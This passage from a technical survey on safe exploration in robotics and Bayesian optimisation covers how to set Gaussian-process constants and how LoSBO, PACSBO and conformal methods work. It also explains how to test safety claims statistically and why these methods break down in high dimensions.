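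3. It drives back along the rest of the path.

When no such path exists, it stops. The method never has to compute the whole set of returnable states, because each path proves that the robot can return.

SafeMDP always had to visit the expander with the widest interval. Here any point with an interval of at least $\varepsilon$ will do, so the robot can choose one that is easy to reach. This also makes the proof short. If $w_n$ is the width of the interval at the $n$th point before the robot measures it, and it takes $N$ measurements, then

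$$N\varepsilon^2 \le \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n^2 \le C_1\,\beta_N\,\gamma_N,$$

where $C_1$ is the same constant as in SafeOpt's bound. The first inequality holds because every interval was at least $\varepsilon$ wide. The second holds because the information gain $\gamma_N$ limits how much $N$ measurements can reveal. For common kernels, $\beta_N\gamma_N$ grows more slowly than $N$, so the robot must eventually stop.

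SafeOpt's bound also grew with the number of points in the reachable region. For the 2,500-point grid, its value for $N/(\beta_N\gamma_N)$ was about 430,000. With the same noise and accuracy, Prajapat and colleagues' bound is about 170, regardless of the grid's resolution.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot never violates the constraint. By the time it stops, it has also certified every state that it could reach and return from if it knew the constraint function to within $\varepsilon$. The second result requires that the system can make small adjustments in any direction. As a counterexample, they describe a pendulum that can turn only anticlockwise. The pendulum can locate an obstacle only by getting close, and by then it can't avoid a collision because it can't turn back. It can still stay safe, but no algorithm could explore everything up to the obstacle.

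Returning to the start after every measurement wastes time, so the main algorithm, SageMPC, plans each measurement from the system's current state and includes a safe way back in every plan. It can also limit exploration to what it needs to reach a goal, as GoOSE does. In 40 simulated runs with a wheeled robot in ten environments, the versions with and without these shortcuts all explored as much as they safely could, but SageMPC finished sooner.

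The researchers also simulated a car that had to find its way past unknown obstacles. The car didn't have to plan a route back to the start, because being able to stop inside the certified area counted as a safe return. In one environment, it had to explore almost everything to get round a large obstacle, which took 146 measurements. In another, the goal was unsafe, and the car stopped at the best place it could safely reach. It never hit an obstacle, and each plan took at most about a quarter of a second to compute.

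The simulations were favourable to the method in several ways. The researchers drew the constraint functions from a GP, and the measurements had almost no noise. The method's confidence intervals extended only about 1.7 standard deviations either side of the prediction, fewer than the theorem requires. Although the car's state included its speed and heading, the unknown constraint depended only on its position, so the GP had to learn a function of only two variables.

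Later work relaxes the assumption that the robot's dynamics are known. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) requires only a linear model that a controller can stabilise. A GP learns the difference between this model and the real system during operation, while a Lyapunov function and convex optimisation keep the system stable and within its constraints. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) continues the work that Akametalu and Fisac began.

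*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) emphasises that when the dynamics are unknown, even a policy used only once during training has to be safe indefinitely. A robot that doesn't know exactly how it moves also can't drive exactly to the point it wants to measure, so a proof that relies on measuring chosen points no longer works. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* deals with this by planning optimistically, as if the uncertain dynamics would turn out in the robot's favour, but it doesn't apply that optimism to the safety requirement.

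## Setting the constants and testing the guarantee

Every guarantee that uses a Gaussian process depends on constants that the designer must fix before the first trial. She cannot try several values and keep the one that works best, as she could in most of machine learning, because a crash may be the only sign of a bad value.

| Constant | Meaning | Error that causes violations | Error that stops expansion |
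|---|---|---|---|
| Length scale of the kernel | Distance over which safety values stay similar | Too long | Too short |
| RKHS norm bound $B$ | How complex the constraint function may be under that kernel | Too small | Too large |
| Lipschitz constant $L$ | How fast the safety value may change | Too small | Too large |
| Noise bound | How far a reading may be from the true value | Too small | Too large |
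| Confidence multiplier | Standard deviations on each side of the prediction | Too small | Too large |

The proofs use a confidence multiplier calculated from the other constants and the data. Engineers usually replace it with a fixed value such as 2 or 3 and so lose the formal guarantee. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants used a shortcut of this kind.

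### From 810 standard deviations to 5

The shortcut is understandable given the older formulas. In Turchetta and colleagues' proof for SafeMDP, the interval extends $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations either side of the prediction, with

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta).$$

Suppose $B = 1$, the information gain $\gamma_t$ is 5, the learner has reached round 100, and $\delta = 0.05$. Then $\beta_t$ is about 659,000, and the interval extends about 810 standard deviations each way. In the Mars experiment, it extended $\sqrt{2}$ standard deviations each way.

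With a multiplier of 810, the learner would hardly move. If it used the kernel from the drone example in the first section and knew that the safety value at one setting was exactly 1, with a threshold of 0, it could certify only settings within about 0.0012 of that one.

Fiedler and colleagues use a much tighter formula, which they derive from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. The interval now extends $\beta_t$ standard deviations, without the square root:

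$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(\mathbf{I} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\mathbf{K}_t\Big) + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the noise variance used in the GP, and $\mathbf{K}_t$ is the matrix of kernel values between the points tried so far. The real noise must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. The first term covers the error that would remain even with noiseless measurements, because the function can still vary between the measured points. The second term covers the error from noise.

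The logarithm of the determinant is at most twice the information gain. With the same numbers as before and $\lambda = R^2$, the multiplier is therefore at most $1 + \sqrt{10 + 6}$, or about 5. The learner in the example could then certify settings up to about 0.2 away. It can also compute the determinant from its own data, so it doesn't need a worst-case value for the information gain.

This removes most of the practical excuse for using a fixed multiplier. But the formula still requires a value for $B$, which directly affects the result. If $B$ were 10, the multiplier would be about 14.

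### Why the norm bound is hard to supply

The RKHS norm limits how much a function can change between two points:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \lVert f \rVert \sqrt{k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')}.$$

With the drone's kernel, a stability margin that decreases from 0.5 to −0.5 over a distance of 1 has a norm of at least 1.1. If the same decrease happens over a distance of 0.1, the norm is at least 10.

A steep drop anywhere in the domain therefore raises the norm, even in a region the learner will never visit. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a parameter $a$ at every step. At $a = 0.9999$ the system settles, and at $a = 1.0001$ it diverges exponentially. After 100,000 steps, the distance has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000 in the first case and grown by about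 the same factor in the second. A function that describes this behaviour has an enormous norm, but the part below $a = 1$ may be quite smooth.

Two readings can show that the norm is at least 10, but no finite number of readings can show that it is no larger, because there could always be a steeper drop between or beyond them. As in the first section, safe data alone can't rule out danger elsewhere.

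An upper bound therefore has to come from prior knowledge, and Fiedler and colleagues looked for a way to get one. The norm can be written as a limit over ever finer sets of points, as a weighted sum over the kernel's components, or, for many common kernels, as an integral that penalises rapid oscillation. These expressions are useful in theory, but the researchers found no realistic case in which an engineer could use one to calculate a bound from what she knows about a machine. She can't just choose a very cautious bound either, because she can't tell whether 10 or 10,000 would be cautious.

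### What wrong constants do in practice

To measure how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues first tested the intervals alone, on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings and computed intervals of two standard deviations. On average, the true function fell outside the intervals at one or more points in 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so the intervals must have been wrong almost every time for some functions and rarely for others.

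They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with a norm of 10, each time from a random safe start. With a fixed multiplier of 2, it tried an unsafe point in 2,862 runs. With the valid formula and the true norm, it never did. With the same formula but an assumed norm of 2.5, it tried unsafe points in 1,338 runs, although $\delta = 0.01$ was meant to limit this to about 100 runs.

That function turned out to be unusually difficult. The next table covers 100 functions, with 10,000 runs each. Performance is how far the final setting gets from the safety threshold towards the function's best value. LoSBO is Fiedler and colleagues' Lipschitz-only method, mentioned earlier.

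| Method | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, fixed multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
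| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average violation rate was below the guaranteed 1%, but the guarantee is supposed to apply to each function separately, and the worst function in the test had a rate of 13%. An engineer with only one machine would face that 13% risk if its constraint function were like the worst one.

Even with the correct norm, caution kept 30% of runs at the starting point, and doubling the norm raised this to 68%. An engineer who sees no progress will be tempted to lower the constant until the algorithm moves, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

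A wrong length scale can be just as dangerous. When Fiedler and colleagues assumed a length scale four times too long, they found violations in 12.57% of all runs. (They also report a rate of 9.43% for the worst function, which can't be lower than the average, so one of the figures must be wrong.) When the assumed length scale was five times too short, performance fell. Using a different type of kernel with the correct length scale made almost no difference.

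### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

LoSBO avoids the norm by taking the GP out of the safety test. The designer supplies $L$ and a noise bound $E$. After a reading $y$ at a point $x$, the algorithm certifies every point $x'$ for which

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

The proof is short. The reading is too high by at most $E$, so the true value at $x$ is at least $y - E$. The Lipschitz rule from the first section then gives

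$$f(x') \ge f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

The seeds are safe by assumption, and every other point enters the certified set by this rule, so every point in the set is safe.

This guarantee has no $\delta$, so a violation is impossible if $L$ and $E$ are correct. The algorithm still uses the GP to choose which certified point to measure next, and a bad kernel can make that choice inefficient but not unsafe. The designer can therefore change the kernel or the confidence multiplier during the run. SafeOpt's guarantee doesn't cover such changes.

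In exchange, LoSBO gives up SafeOpt's ability to narrow an interval by averaging repeated readings. It bases each certificate on a single reading, so a repeat helps only if it is higher. SafeOpt's proof that it eventually explores everything it can safely reach also doesn't apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, though they saw none in their tests.

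The noise bound is also a stronger assumption than it looks, because Gaussian noise can exceed any value of $E$. If the engineer sets $E$ to three standard deviations, each reading has about a 0.13% chance of being too high by more than $E$, and the chance of at least one such reading in 100 is about 13%. Not every such reading would cause a violation, but the guarantee no longer rules one out.

LoSBO's zero violations in the table are little evidence of how safe it would be on a real machine. The researchers computed $L$ from the true function, added 10%, and set $E$ to twice the real noise limit. The proof already rules out violations under these conditions. The test does show that LoSBO can explore well when its constants are right.

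#### Is a Lipschitz constant any easier to know?

Tokmak and colleagues object that LoSBO replaces one unknown constant with two, the noise bound and the Lipschitz constant, and that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as an RKHS norm. They are right about estimation from data. Measurements give only a lower bound on the steepest slope. Fiedler and colleagues themselves reject estimating $L$ during the search, because the learner would have to take the necessary measurements safely before it knew $L$.

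But an engineer may know a Lipschitz constant without estimating it from such data, because it has units that she understands, such as loss of stability margin per unit of gain. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physics or a detailed simulation, but no comparable method exists for the norm.

The Lipschitz assumption is also weaker than a bound on the RKHS norm. With the drone's kernel, the inequality for the RKHS norm implies that a function with a norm of at most $B$ changes by at most $B$ per unit of distance, so a norm bound also gives a Lipschitz constant. The reverse isn't true, because a function with a sharp corner can have a small Lipschitz constant but no finite norm under this kernel.

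So LoSBO assumes less than SafeOpt about the function but more about the noise. This makes it the better choice where engineers have a trustworthy simulator and sensors with a hard error limit. If the simulator leaves out the effect that makes the real machine unstable, its value for $L$ will be too small, and LoSBO will be unsafe as well.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but try to estimate it. The norm of the GP's prediction is an easy estimate to compute, but it is usually too low because the prediction is smooth wherever there are no data.

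Tokmak, Schön and Baumann's first algorithm, *PACSBO* (2024), trains a neural network to predict the true norm from the norm of the GP's prediction and how densely the learner has sampled. It then checks the estimate against thousands of random functions that fit the same readings. The estimate must exceed the average norm of these functions by a margin that allows for the limited number of samples. In three examples with a true norm of 1, the smallest estimate that passed was 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The learner therefore becomes less cautious as it collects data.

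The proof assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of the real function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that some functions break this assumption, particularly when the true norm is very large and there are few readings. The proof covers only the norm estimate, not the safety of the trials.

The 2025 version does have a safety theorem. At each round it works as follows:

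1. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far.
2. It sorts them by norm and discards a limited number of the largest. With the researchers' settings, this is just under 80.
3. It takes the largest remaining norm as its bound, unless a neural network's estimate is higher.
4. It uses this bound to compute the confidence intervals and the certified safe set.

The settings allow a 10% chance that the norm estimate is too low and a 1% chance that the intervals are wrong for other reasons. The whole run is therefore safe with probability at least $0.9 \times 0.99$, or about 89%. This bound holds with 99% confidence, because it depends on which random functions the algorithm drew.

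The algorithm also computes separate norms for small regions around the points it has tried. In the example with the parameter $a$, the function is smooth where $a$ is below 1, so the algorithm could use a small norm there instead of the enormous norm of the whole function.

In a test with 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two (1%), well below the 10% that the settings allow. The algorithm also tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm, in 30 trials without violating a constraint.

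However, the theorem assumes that the norm of the real constraint function behaves like another draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution real constraint functions come from, and that their random functions amount to a prior belief about it. The 200 test functions don't show whether that belief is right, because the researchers built them from the same kind of random sum. The method has replaced a guess about one number with a guess about a distribution. This may well be a better guess, since the algorithm corrects it as data come in, but the data can't confirm it.

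### Noise bounds and data from similar systems

The noise can also break the assumptions. A sensor may be less accurate at some settings than at others, or occasionally produce readings that are far off. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) handles both cases, provided the designer can sample from the noise distribution.

In each round, the algorithm draws $m$ samples of the noise and uses the largest as its bound. A bound is bad if real noise would exceed it more than 10% of the time. One sample falls below a bad bound with probability less than 0.9, so the probability that all $m$ do is less than $0.9^m$. The algorithm chooses $m$ so that the chance of ever using a bad bound, over all rounds, is at most 0.1%. For a single unknown function, this takes 71 samples in the first round and 158 in the hundredth.

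In one test, the noise had heavy tails and grew with the parameter. Standard SafeOpt-type intervals led to constraint violations, whereas the new ones didn't. But the researchers had set the standard method's noise level to $10^{-5}$, thousands of times too small over most of the range. The test shows that a wrong noise level is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the standard method fails with a sensible one. The new method still requires the designer to know the RKHS norm.

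Data from similar machines may be a more practical source of constants. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) use records from related systems, such as earlier tuning sessions on the same robot under other conditions, to train neural networks that provide the GP's mean and kernel. Their method then chooses the remaining settings by checking how often the GP's intervals contain the recorded values and how narrow they are, since very wide intervals would be correct but useless. On benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, the learned priors made the search faster without making it less safe.

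The earlier systems have to be representative of the new one. This is easier to judge than an RKHS norm, because an engineer can check whether the new robot carries a heavier load or has a worn joint. The method doesn't help with the first machine of its kind, and someone must have collected the earlier records without causing damage.

### Accepting a target rate of violations

Conformal methods need no norm, Lipschitz constant or correct kernel. The designer instead chooses a share of trials that may be unsafe, and the algorithm becomes more cautious whenever it is using up that allowance too fast. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, describe and extend a rule of this kind from Zhang and colleagues (2024). After each trial, it updates a running score $\Delta$ and then the confidence multiplier:

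$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha'), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = F^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{1 + \Delta_{t+1}}{2}\Big).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the trial violated a constraint and 0 if it was safe, $\eta$ is a step size, and $\alpha'$ is slightly lower than the target rate. $F^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the rule treats values of $\Delta$ above 1 as 1 and values below 0 as 0.

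Suppose the target is 10% over 100 trials, with $\eta = 0.05$ and a starting score of 0.9. The formula for $\alpha'$ then gives about 0.071, and the multiplier starts at 1.64. If the first three trials are violations, the following happens:

| After | Score | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| First violation | 0.946 | 1.93 |
| Second violation | 0.993 | 2.69 |
| Third violation | 1.039 | Infinite |

When the multiplier is infinite, the learner can certify only its seed set. Each safe trial there lowers the score by about 0.0035, so the learner has to stay for 12 trials before it can explore again. The guarantee works without assumptions about the constraint function because the learner can always stop the count from rising by going back to the seeds, however wrong the GP is.

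In tests reported by its developers at King's College London, the method met its target for film recommendations, where SafeOpt didn't. In a simulated chemical reactor with noisy readings, it met its target at every noise level, while SafeOpt did so only when the noise was strong enough.

Avery and colleagues apply the idea to medical trials, where a new drug must not be much worse for a patient than the standard one would have been. Nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on the standard drug, so their method predicts this from earlier patients, with a margin for error. It also lowers the permitted violation rate to allow for cases where the margin is too small.

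The target can't be zero, because the learner discovers errors in its model by making unsafe trials. Sridharan and Yoo's result in the first section shows that a learner that assumes nothing about untried points can't avoid such trials. A ten per cent rate is reasonable for films that a user might dislike, but far too high for a robot that breaks when it falls. The guarantee also covers only how often violations happen, not how severe they are, so a fatal reaction to a drug counts the same as a mild one.

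### How to test a claim of safety

The first thing to check in an experiment is whether the researchers counted violations during training, because a count taken only afterward doesn't show whether exploration was safe. In Fiedler and colleagues' table, SafeOpt with a fixed multiplier of 2 found better final settings than SafeOpt with valid intervals, so a test of the final settings alone would have ranked the unsafe version above the safe one.

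The number of runs matters as well. If each run has a probability $p$ of at least one violation, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs, all without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
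| 300 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The approximation $3/n$ is good for larger $n$ but too high for five runs, where it gives 60%. Five runs are common in reinforcement learning. Wagner and colleagues, for instance, trained each algorithm with five random initialisations. If all five runs of an algorithm were free of violations, its true violation rate could still be as high as 45%.

The trials within a run aren't independent, because they all depend on the same kernel and the same early readings. If the kernel is wrong, many of them may be unsafe. Berkenkamp and colleagues' 30 safe trials with a quadrotor belong to a single run, so they are very weak evidence of how often a new run would go wrong.

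Runs on a single function also give no evidence about other functions. Ten thousand safe runs limit the rate of unsafe runs to 0.03%, but only for that function. To learn how common bad functions are, a tester needs to try many functions, and even if 100 of them produce no unsafe runs, up to 3% of similar functions still might.

Researchers often draw test functions from the kernel that the algorithm assumes, which tests the proof and the code under ideal conditions. A more informative test deliberately uses wrong constants and shows how quickly violations increase. Fiedler and colleagues did this with the norm and the length scale.

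On real hardware, the tester may not know whether a violation occurred, because noise can push a safe setting's reading below the threshold or an unsafe setting's reading above it. Fiedler and colleagues recommend doubling LoSBO's noise bound if false alarms would be disruptive, for example by triggering an emergency stop. In a simulation, the tester can avoid this uncertainty by counting violations from the true values.

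Finally, tests should report how much an algorithm explores as well as how often it violates the constraints, because an algorithm that never leaves its seed set will have no violations. Much of SafeOpt's safety record with an assumed norm of 20 came from not leaving the seed set.

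## Why the methods stop at a few dimensions

Most of the methods with guarantees have worked only on problems with two to six dimensions, though the meaning of "dimension" varies by method. For SafeOpt it means the number of parameters that the engineer tunes, and for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability it means the number of state variables. For a Gaussian process (GP) it means the number of inputs to the constraint function, which can be smaller, as it was for Prajapat and colleagues' simulated car.

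As the number of dimensions grows, the methods need more memory, more measurements and wider safety margins. These problems have different causes, so solving one may not help with the others.

### Grids run out of memory

A grid with 100 points per axis has $10^6$ cells in three dimensions and $10^{12}$ in six. At 8 bytes per cell, the first takes 8 megabytes and the second 8 terabytes. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that a robot arm usually has at least two state variables per joint, a position and a velocity. An arm with seven joints therefore needs $10^{28}$ cells. Choosing the controls can add a second exponential factor. If the solver tries ten settings for each of seven motors, it must compare $10^7$ combinations in every cell.

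Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, computed the safe set of a vehicle on a race track. The vehicle had five state variables: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. Their grid had 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million in total. With 100 points on every axis it would have had 10 billion, but they used far fewer for speed and turn rate. They put the limit for standard hardware at six dimensions, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts it at roughly five or six.

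Faster computers raise this limit very little. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that handles a four-dimensional pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds. A robot could use it to recompute its safe set many times a second, for example when the wind changes. At the same numerical precision, the solver is about 6 to 18 times faster than a standard library. But the grid has 31 points per axis, so each extra dimension multiplies the number of cells by 31, which more than cancels the speed-up. If the running time grew only in proportion to the number of cells, the same solver would need 15 seconds in six dimensions and about four hours in eight, where storing the values alone would require 3.4 terabytes.

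Grids are a bigger problem for SafeOpt because it repeats its calculations in every round. With three parameters and 100 values for each, it needs a GP prediction for a million settings before every trial. To find the expanders, it also has to check whether each certified setting could certify an uncertified one. If half the settings are certified, a naive check involves 250 billion pairs. SafeOpt is therefore hard to apply beyond three dimensions. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) points out that even without a grid, choosing the next trial means searching a high-dimensional space with many local optima.

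These limits apply to methods that store or check a value at every grid point. For a linear system with quadratic costs, a small matrix can represent the whole value function without a grid. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) uses random sampling on a pursuit problem with 45 state variables, for which a grid would need about $10^{90}$ cells.

### Shields and the number of abstract states

A shield doesn't need a fine grid, but its abstraction has a separate state for every combination of the features it tracks. The game for the water tank had 602 states. With a shared safety rule, the game for two such tanks has $602^2$, or about 360,000, and the game for four has about 130 billion. If the tanks are independent, the designer can compute a separate shield for each. A rule such as "never open more than two valves at once" connects them, so the designer may have to compute one shield for all the tanks together.

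Yes-or-no features cause the same growth. In *Pac-Man*, for example, each dot that Jansen and colleagues left out of their safety model would have doubled the number of states if they had included it.

Many machines have both continuous and discrete variables, such as a vehicle's speed and its gear. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a grid algorithm for such systems. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables and quadratically with the number of discrete modes. A machine with 20 on-off switches has about a million modes, so the algorithm may have to consider about a trillion pairs of modes at each step.

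Computing the exact reachable set is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, so no algorithm can do it in every case, although useful approximations aren't ruled out. Moldovan and Abbeel showed that finding δ-safe policies is NP-hard, which is also a property of the problem, not of their algorithm.

### What researchers have reached

The table lists some of the dimensions that the tests in this and earlier sections reached.

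| Work | Year | What the dimensions are | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akametalu and colleagues; Fisac and colleagues | 2014; 2017 | State variables of a quadrotor model | 2 or 3 |
| Sui and colleagues, spinal cord data | 2015 | Numbers that describe an electrode configuration | 4 |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, quadrotor | 2016 | Controller parameters, plus speed in one test | 2 or 3 |
| Turchetta and colleagues, SafeMDP | 2016 | Position on a map | 2 |
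| Bottero and colleagues, ISE | 2022 | Inputs to an artificial function | 5 |
| Prajapat and colleagues | 2024 | Position, the only input to the constraint | 2 |
| Weekly and Bayen | 2026 | State variables, solved in real time | 4 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2026 | State variables of a vehicle | 5 |

The spinal cord test could use four dimensions because there were only 126 electrode configurations to choose from. Kirschner and colleagues tuned a laser with up to 40 parameters, but they searched along one line at a time.

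### A certificate covers only a ball

Suppose the computer had unlimited memory. The learner would still need enough measurements to certify the region it wants to explore.

Under the Lipschitz rule, a measurement certifies every point within a distance of $(l - h)/L$, where $l$ is the lower bound on the safety value at the measured point. In two dimensions this region is a disc, in three it is a ball, and in higher dimensions it is the equivalent of a ball. A ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions has the volume

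$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\, r^d,$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. To cover a cube with sides of length 1, the learner needs at least as many balls as it takes to match the cube's volume.

| Dimensions | Least number of measurements for $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 239 |
| 4 | 2,027 |
| 6 | About 190,000 |
| 10 | About 3.9 billion |

The real number is higher, because balls have to overlap to leave no gaps. If the engineer doubles $L$ to be safe, she halves the radius, which multiplies the numbers in the table by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten.

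Every algorithm that relies only on a Lipschitz constant and must certify the whole cube has this problem. Suppose the true safety value is $h + 0.1L$ everywhere, so the entire cube is safe. For any point more than 0.1 away from all the measurements, another function matches every measurement and respects the Lipschitz constant but is below $h$ at that point. The learner can't certify the point without ruling that function out, so it needs a measurement within 0.1 of every point in the cube.

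But the learner may not need to certify the whole cube. Moving from one face to the opposite face in steps of 0.1 takes about ten measurements in any number of dimensions. The numbers in the table apply to a learner that doesn't know which direction is worth exploring, or that has to find the best point anywhere in the cube.

An exact GP also needs a lot of memory when there are many measurements. It stores a kernel value for every pair, so 190,000 measurements would need a matrix of about 300 gigabytes.

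### How much there is to learn

A kernel can do better than a Lipschitz constant because it also assumes that the function is smooth, so several readings together can show its trend. The information gain $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ readings can reveal about the function. If $\gamma_t$ levels off early, a few readings are enough to predict the rest. It levels off later in high dimensions because there are more regions to learn. If the function varies over a tenth of the range in each dimension, there are about ten regions in one dimension and about a million in six.

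Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, give bounds for the two most common families of kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, which the drone example used, and for the Matérn kernel they are

$$\gamma_t = O\big((\log t)^{d+1}\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \gamma_t = O\Big(t^{\frac{d}{2\nu+d}}\,(\log t)^{\frac{2\nu}{2\nu+d}}\Big).$$

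The Matérn kernel's parameter $\nu$ sets how smooth the functions are. As $\nu$ increases, the kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel. Rougher functions have more detail to learn, so their information gain grows faster.

#### The limit in SafeMDP's proof

The proof for SafeMDP guarantees complete exploration once the number of measurements $t$ satisfies

$$\frac{t}{\beta_t\,\gamma_t} \ge \frac{C\,|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

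where $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|$ is the number of states that the agent can safely reach. The formula for $\beta_t$ itself contains $\gamma_t$, so the denominator on the left grows roughly like $\gamma_t^2$. With a Matérn kernel, and ignoring logarithms, the left side grows like

$$t^{\,1 - \frac{2d}{2\nu+d}} = t^{\frac{2\nu-d}{2\nu+d}}.$$

The exponent is positive only if $d$ is less than $2\nu$. Turchetta and colleagues used $\nu = 5/2$ for their Mars terrain, which allows at most four dimensions. This condition follows from the two papers' formulas, but neither paper states it.

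| Dimensions ($\nu = 5/2$) | Growth of the left side | Increase in $t$ that raises the left side tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $t^{2/3}$ | 32 times |
| 2 | $t^{3/7}$ | 215 times |
| 3 | $t^{1/4}$ | 10,000 times |
| 4 | $t^{1/9}$ | A billion times |
| 5 or more | None | Impossible |

So the proof has little practical use well before five dimensions. In four dimensions, the formula requires a billion times as many measurements to improve the accuracy $\varepsilon$ by a factor of about three.

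A tighter bound on the information gain can't remove this condition, because the Matérn bound already matches a known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The bound available when SafeMDP appeared, before Vakili and colleagues improved it, had $d(d+1)$ in place of $d$ in the exponent. With that bound, the same calculation allows only one dimension, although the rover's map had two.

SafeMDP's theorem still holds in higher dimensions because it assumes a finite number of states. Once the agent has measured every state many times, further measurements add little, so the information gain grows only logarithmically, even with a rough kernel. The theorem therefore always gives a finite number of measurements, but this number can grow with roughly the cube of the number of states, which is exponential in the dimension.

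Prajapat and colleagues work in continuous space, so they can't rely on a finite number of states. They assume that $\beta_t\gamma_t$ grows more slowly than $t$, and describe this as unrestrictive for common kernels with "sufficient eigen decay". Because their $\beta_t$ also contains $\gamma_t$, the assumption again requires $d < 2\nu$ for a Matérn kernel.

These limits apply to the proofs, but not necessarily to the algorithms. If $\beta$ is a constant, as in the Mars experiment, the left side becomes proportional to $t/\gamma_t$ and grows in any number of dimensions. Vakili and colleagues also mention a variant of GP-UCB that avoids the extra factor of $\gamma_t$ by splitting its data into independent batches. This variant doesn't handle safety constraints, but it shows that the restriction to $d < 2\nu$ doesn't come from the difficulty of learning the function.

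#### Smoother functions

The squared-exponential kernel has no such cut-off, because any power of $\log t$ eventually grows more slowly than $t$. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009), which introduced the GP-UCB rule, concludes that the kernel's smoothness "effectively combats the curse of dimensionality".

That is true for large enough $t$, but $t$ may have to be very large. If $\gamma_t$ grows like $(\log t)^{d+1}$, then $t/\gamma_t^2$ falls at first and starts to rise only after $e^{2(d+1)}$ measurements. This is about 400 measurements in two dimensions, 1.2 million in six and 3.6 billion in ten. The real constraint function also has to be as smooth as the squared-exponential kernel assumes. Many systems change suddenly, such as when a wheel starts to slip, and the kernel would then make the learner overconfident.

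### Caution that compounds

Long tasks also make it harder to certify anything new as safe, even in one dimension. Turchetta and colleagues describe a "probability budget" for failure that shrinks with every step beyond the known safe set. If the allowed probability of failure is 5% over 1,000 steps, an even split leaves 0.005% per step. With Gaussian errors, this raises the required safety margin from 1.6 to 3.9 standard deviations, and a million steps would raise it to 5.3. Splitting the budget therefore makes the learner more cautious, but it rarely stops exploration by itself.

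Errors in the dynamics are more serious because they can grow. Suppose a drone's position may differ from the model's prediction by up to 1 cm after one step, and that each step also multiplies the existing error by a factor $a$. After $n$ steps, the worst-case error in metres is

$$0.01 \times (1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{n-1}).$$

| Factor $a$ | After 10 steps | After 30 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
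| 0.9 | 7 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 30 cm | 1 m |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 1.6 m | 1.4 km |

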